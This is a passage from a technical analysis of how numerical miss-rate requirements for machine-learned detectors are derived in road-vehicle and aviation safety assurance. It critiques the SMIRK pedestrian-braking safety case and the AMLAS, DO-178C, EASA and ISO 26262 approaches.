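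| Probability of missing one sign | None given | Number of signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detections required per sign | None given | Frame rate and decision software |
| Share of images with a correct detection | 95% within 80 metres | Analysis of the preceding factors, speed and braking |
| Mean average precision | At least 0.90 | Trade-off between several requirements |

The steps are in a sound order and match the route from a hazard rate to a miss rate per image. But the first three values are missing, so a reader cannot check where the 95 per cent comes from. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and adds that a careful, competent human driver could provide the benchmark for missed signs, but it does not give a value either.

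This example uses invented values to show how much depends on the missing ones. Suppose the car is allowed to miss one stop sign in 100,000 miles and passes 20 signs per 1,000 miles. It can then miss one sign in 2,000, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose also that the software has ten images of each sign and the network misses the sign in each image with a probability of 5 per cent. The probability that the car misses the sign then depends on how many detections the software requires and on whether the misses are independent.

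| Rule and assumption | Probability of missing a sign | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Six detections in ten, independent misses | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 |
| Eight detections in ten, independent misses | 0.012 | 23 |
| All misses fall on the same signs | 0.05 | 100 |

The same 95 per cent requirement is therefore more than strict enough in one design and far too lenient in another.

The step from 95 per cent to a mean average precision of 0.90 has a further weakness. To calculate average precision, testers gradually lower the detector's decision threshold and record the recall (the share of real signs it detects) and the precision (the share of its detections that are real signs) at each setting. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the mean is taken over several classes or criteria for how well a predicted box must fit.

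Hawkins chose this score because it combines missed signs, false detections and errors in position. But a detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs, never finds the rest and makes no false detections can score exactly 0.90. That detector meets the requirement for the model but misses twice as many images as the safety requirement allows. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must justify the threshold against the safety requirements, but the example contains no such justification. Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance.

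False detections have a separate limit. As Paterson and colleagues word it, the probability of detecting a sign where none exists must be below 1 per cent per image. At ten images a second, this limit would permit up to 360 false detections an hour, so the decision software has to filter out nearly all of them.

The model also has to reach a score of 0.90 in conditions from no fog to heavy fog. In tests on artificially altered images, the selected model reached this score up to a haze level of 0.5, but the example does not relate that level to real fog. Hawkins suggests that such a finding could lead the vehicle's designers to restrict operation to a certain level of fog. This would change the operational design domain but not the required score.

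### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case, with software and data, for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, part of what they call a safety cage, rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

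The safety case for SMIRK follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. Its six stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Following them produced 34 pieces of evidence, even though SMIRK only has to handle one pedestrian at a time on a rural road in clear daylight.

The table compares the main numerical requirements with the results on a separate verification set.

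| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but neither version meets all four as written. The network alone produces too many false detections, and the network with the safety cage misses pedestrians in too many sequences. The written requirement for sequences allows a failure rate of only 1 per cent, while the results table in their paper uses a limit of 3 per cent.

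#### Where the numbers came from

The 93 per cent comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which gives "an accuracy of at least 0.93" in identifying people as an example of a performance requirement and does not derive the number from a risk. Borg and colleagues adapted most of their other requirements from an earlier paper on detecting pedestrians at crossings. Another paper inspired their limits on misses and false detections per image.

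The SMIRK paper reports that the 93 per cent was checked in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. These checks show that SMIRK can reach that figure, but not how many collisions a system with that accuracy would cause. The AMLAS guidance warns that model metrics do not measure risk directly. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, but both errors count equally in an accuracy score.

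The much stricter limit on false detections has a safety rationale. According to the hazard analysis, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but can do nothing when the car brakes for no reason. This explains why the limit on false detections should be lower than the limit on missed pedestrians, but not why the limits should be 0.1 and 7 per cent respectively.

#### Misses that cluster

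SMIRK's results also suggest that misses are not independent. With the safety cage, the system misses about 2 per cent of the images that show a pedestrian within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, about 0.37 per cent of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The measured share is 2.3 per cent, about six times as high. For the network alone, the measured share is about 70 times the share expected if misses were independent.

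The verification set contains three pedestrian figures that did not appear in training: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Adding the safety cage increases the number of missed images by 2,762, of which 2,546 show the construction worker. The cage is meant to reject objects that don't resemble the training data, and it appears to reject some images of the construction worker because his work clothes differ from the clothes in that data.

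In the running system, once the cage rejects an object, it remains rejected whatever later images show. The designers chose this rule to prevent needless braking for cones and other shapes. However, if the cage wrongly rejects a pedestrian even once, the system misses that pedestrian for the rest of the encounter, so a longer window of images would not help.

#### How far the tests reach

The verification set has 208,884 images, but they come from fewer than 1,900 simulated recordings. The three figures in them walk or run along prescribed lines in nearly unchanging scenery. The large number of images therefore supports precise statements about how the network treats these figures in the simulator, but provides little evidence of how it would treat the variety of people on a real road.

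Borg and colleagues also tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and was hit at almost the car's original speed of 16 metres per second. That scenario still counts as a pass because the criterion was whether SMIRK braked.

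Variants with randomly altered speeds and distances also passed, and SMIRK did not brake for any of the simple shapes. Even if all 50 pedestrian runs had been a random sample of real encounters, they would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6 per cent of such encounters.

The safety case is valuable because it is open enough for readers to see these weaknesses. They can trace each requirement to its source, find the conflicting limits and see which figure the cage rejects. The case also shows that developers can assemble all the evidence AMLAS specifies without deriving a permitted miss rate from a tolerable rate of harm.

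### Severity and software in aviation

Aircraft designers start with the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. For large aeroplanes, each severity category determines both a development assurance level (DAL) and a numerical objective for failure probability.

| Severity of the failure | DAL | Objective per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Below 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | B | Below 10⁻⁷ |
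| Major | C | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | D | Below 10⁻³ |

The objective applies to the failure condition, such as the loss of a warning, and engineers check it by adding up hardware failure rates in a fault tree. The DAL applies to the development of the systems and software involved. For each DAL, DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lists objectives for planning, reviews and tests. At DAL C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At DAL B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at DAL A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can affect the decision's outcome by itself.

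DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, because design faults are systematic and rates such as 10⁻⁹ are too low to test. Safety engineers therefore may not enter 10⁻⁹ in a fault tree as the failure rate of a program developed to DAL A.

Leaving software out of the fault tree works less well for a trained model, because its developers know that errors will remain however carefully they work. For the runway-sign detector, Pai therefore still applies the DAL to development but also adds the model's errors to the fault tree.

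### EASA's guidance and the joint standard

In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. It covers applications that assist people or work with them, and introduces "learning assurance", a set of development steps for data and training that complements conventional software assurance. The rigour of these steps depends on the development assurance level (DAL). EASA anticipated limits on approving learned components at the two highest levels, DAL A and B, until the industry has more experience.

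The paper calls for applicants to define performance metrics for the learned component and to bound how well it generalizes. An error budget needs both, but Pai's criticism that aviation guidance does not settle which metric values follow from a safety objective still applies. An applicant with an objective of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour must derive the permitted miss rate and convince the authority that the derivation is valid.

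EASA followed the concept paper with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI, acceptable ways of meeting them, and guidance. The proposal opened a consultation, so it did not bind applicants. EASA planned a further proposal to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are also writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for conventional software. It was still unfinished when EASA published its proposal. Until authorities recognise a finished standard, applicants have to agree on their methods with the authority for each project.

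### What a higher level changes

The two sectors are more alike in their treatment of software than their different levels suggest.

| Part of the system | Does a higher level tighten the number? | Does it require more rigorous development? |
|---|---|---|
| Road-vehicle hardware | Yes, between ASIL B or C and ASIL D | Yes |
| Road-vehicle software | No | Yes |
| Learned component in a road vehicle | Only if the developers derive a number from the risk | Yes, where ISO 26262 methods apply |
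| Aircraft function as a whole | Yes, because greater severity sets a stricter objective | Yes |
| Aircraft software | No | Yes |
| Learned component in an aircraft | Left to the applicant to derive | Yes |

A numerical target for a learned component can be derived more directly in aviation, because each severity category already has a probability objective. Suppose a reassessment found that a failure of the runway-sign warning was major instead of minor. The DAL would rise from D to C, and the objective would become a hundred times stricter. If the detector kept the same share of the objective, it could miss only one sign in 500,000 instead of one in 5,000. With the same window of 12 images, the permitted miss rate per image would fall from 0.124 to about 0.061 if misses are independent. Testing the new limit directly at 95 per cent confidence would require about 1.5 million encounters without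 a missed sign, instead of 15,000.

An ASIL has no comparable number for a model's errors. Applying the hardware target to a model at ASIL D would allow only one missed pedestrian in a billion if the vehicle encounters ten an hour, and nobody could demonstrate that rate by testing. The target was also written for random hardware failures and doesn't account for how often a missed pedestrian leads to a collision. An acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 is a better starting point because engineers can include that probability when they calculate the test threshold.

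Higher risk should lead to both a stricter numerical requirement and more rigorous development. Both are needed because a stricter limit on the miss rate does not ensure that the test data include construction workers, and a more thorough review of the data does not show how often the model misses them. The numerical requirements in SMIRK and in BSI's example do not refer to an ASIL, so reclassifying either function from ASIL B to ASIL D would add development measures but leave the 93 or 95 per cent requirement unchanged.
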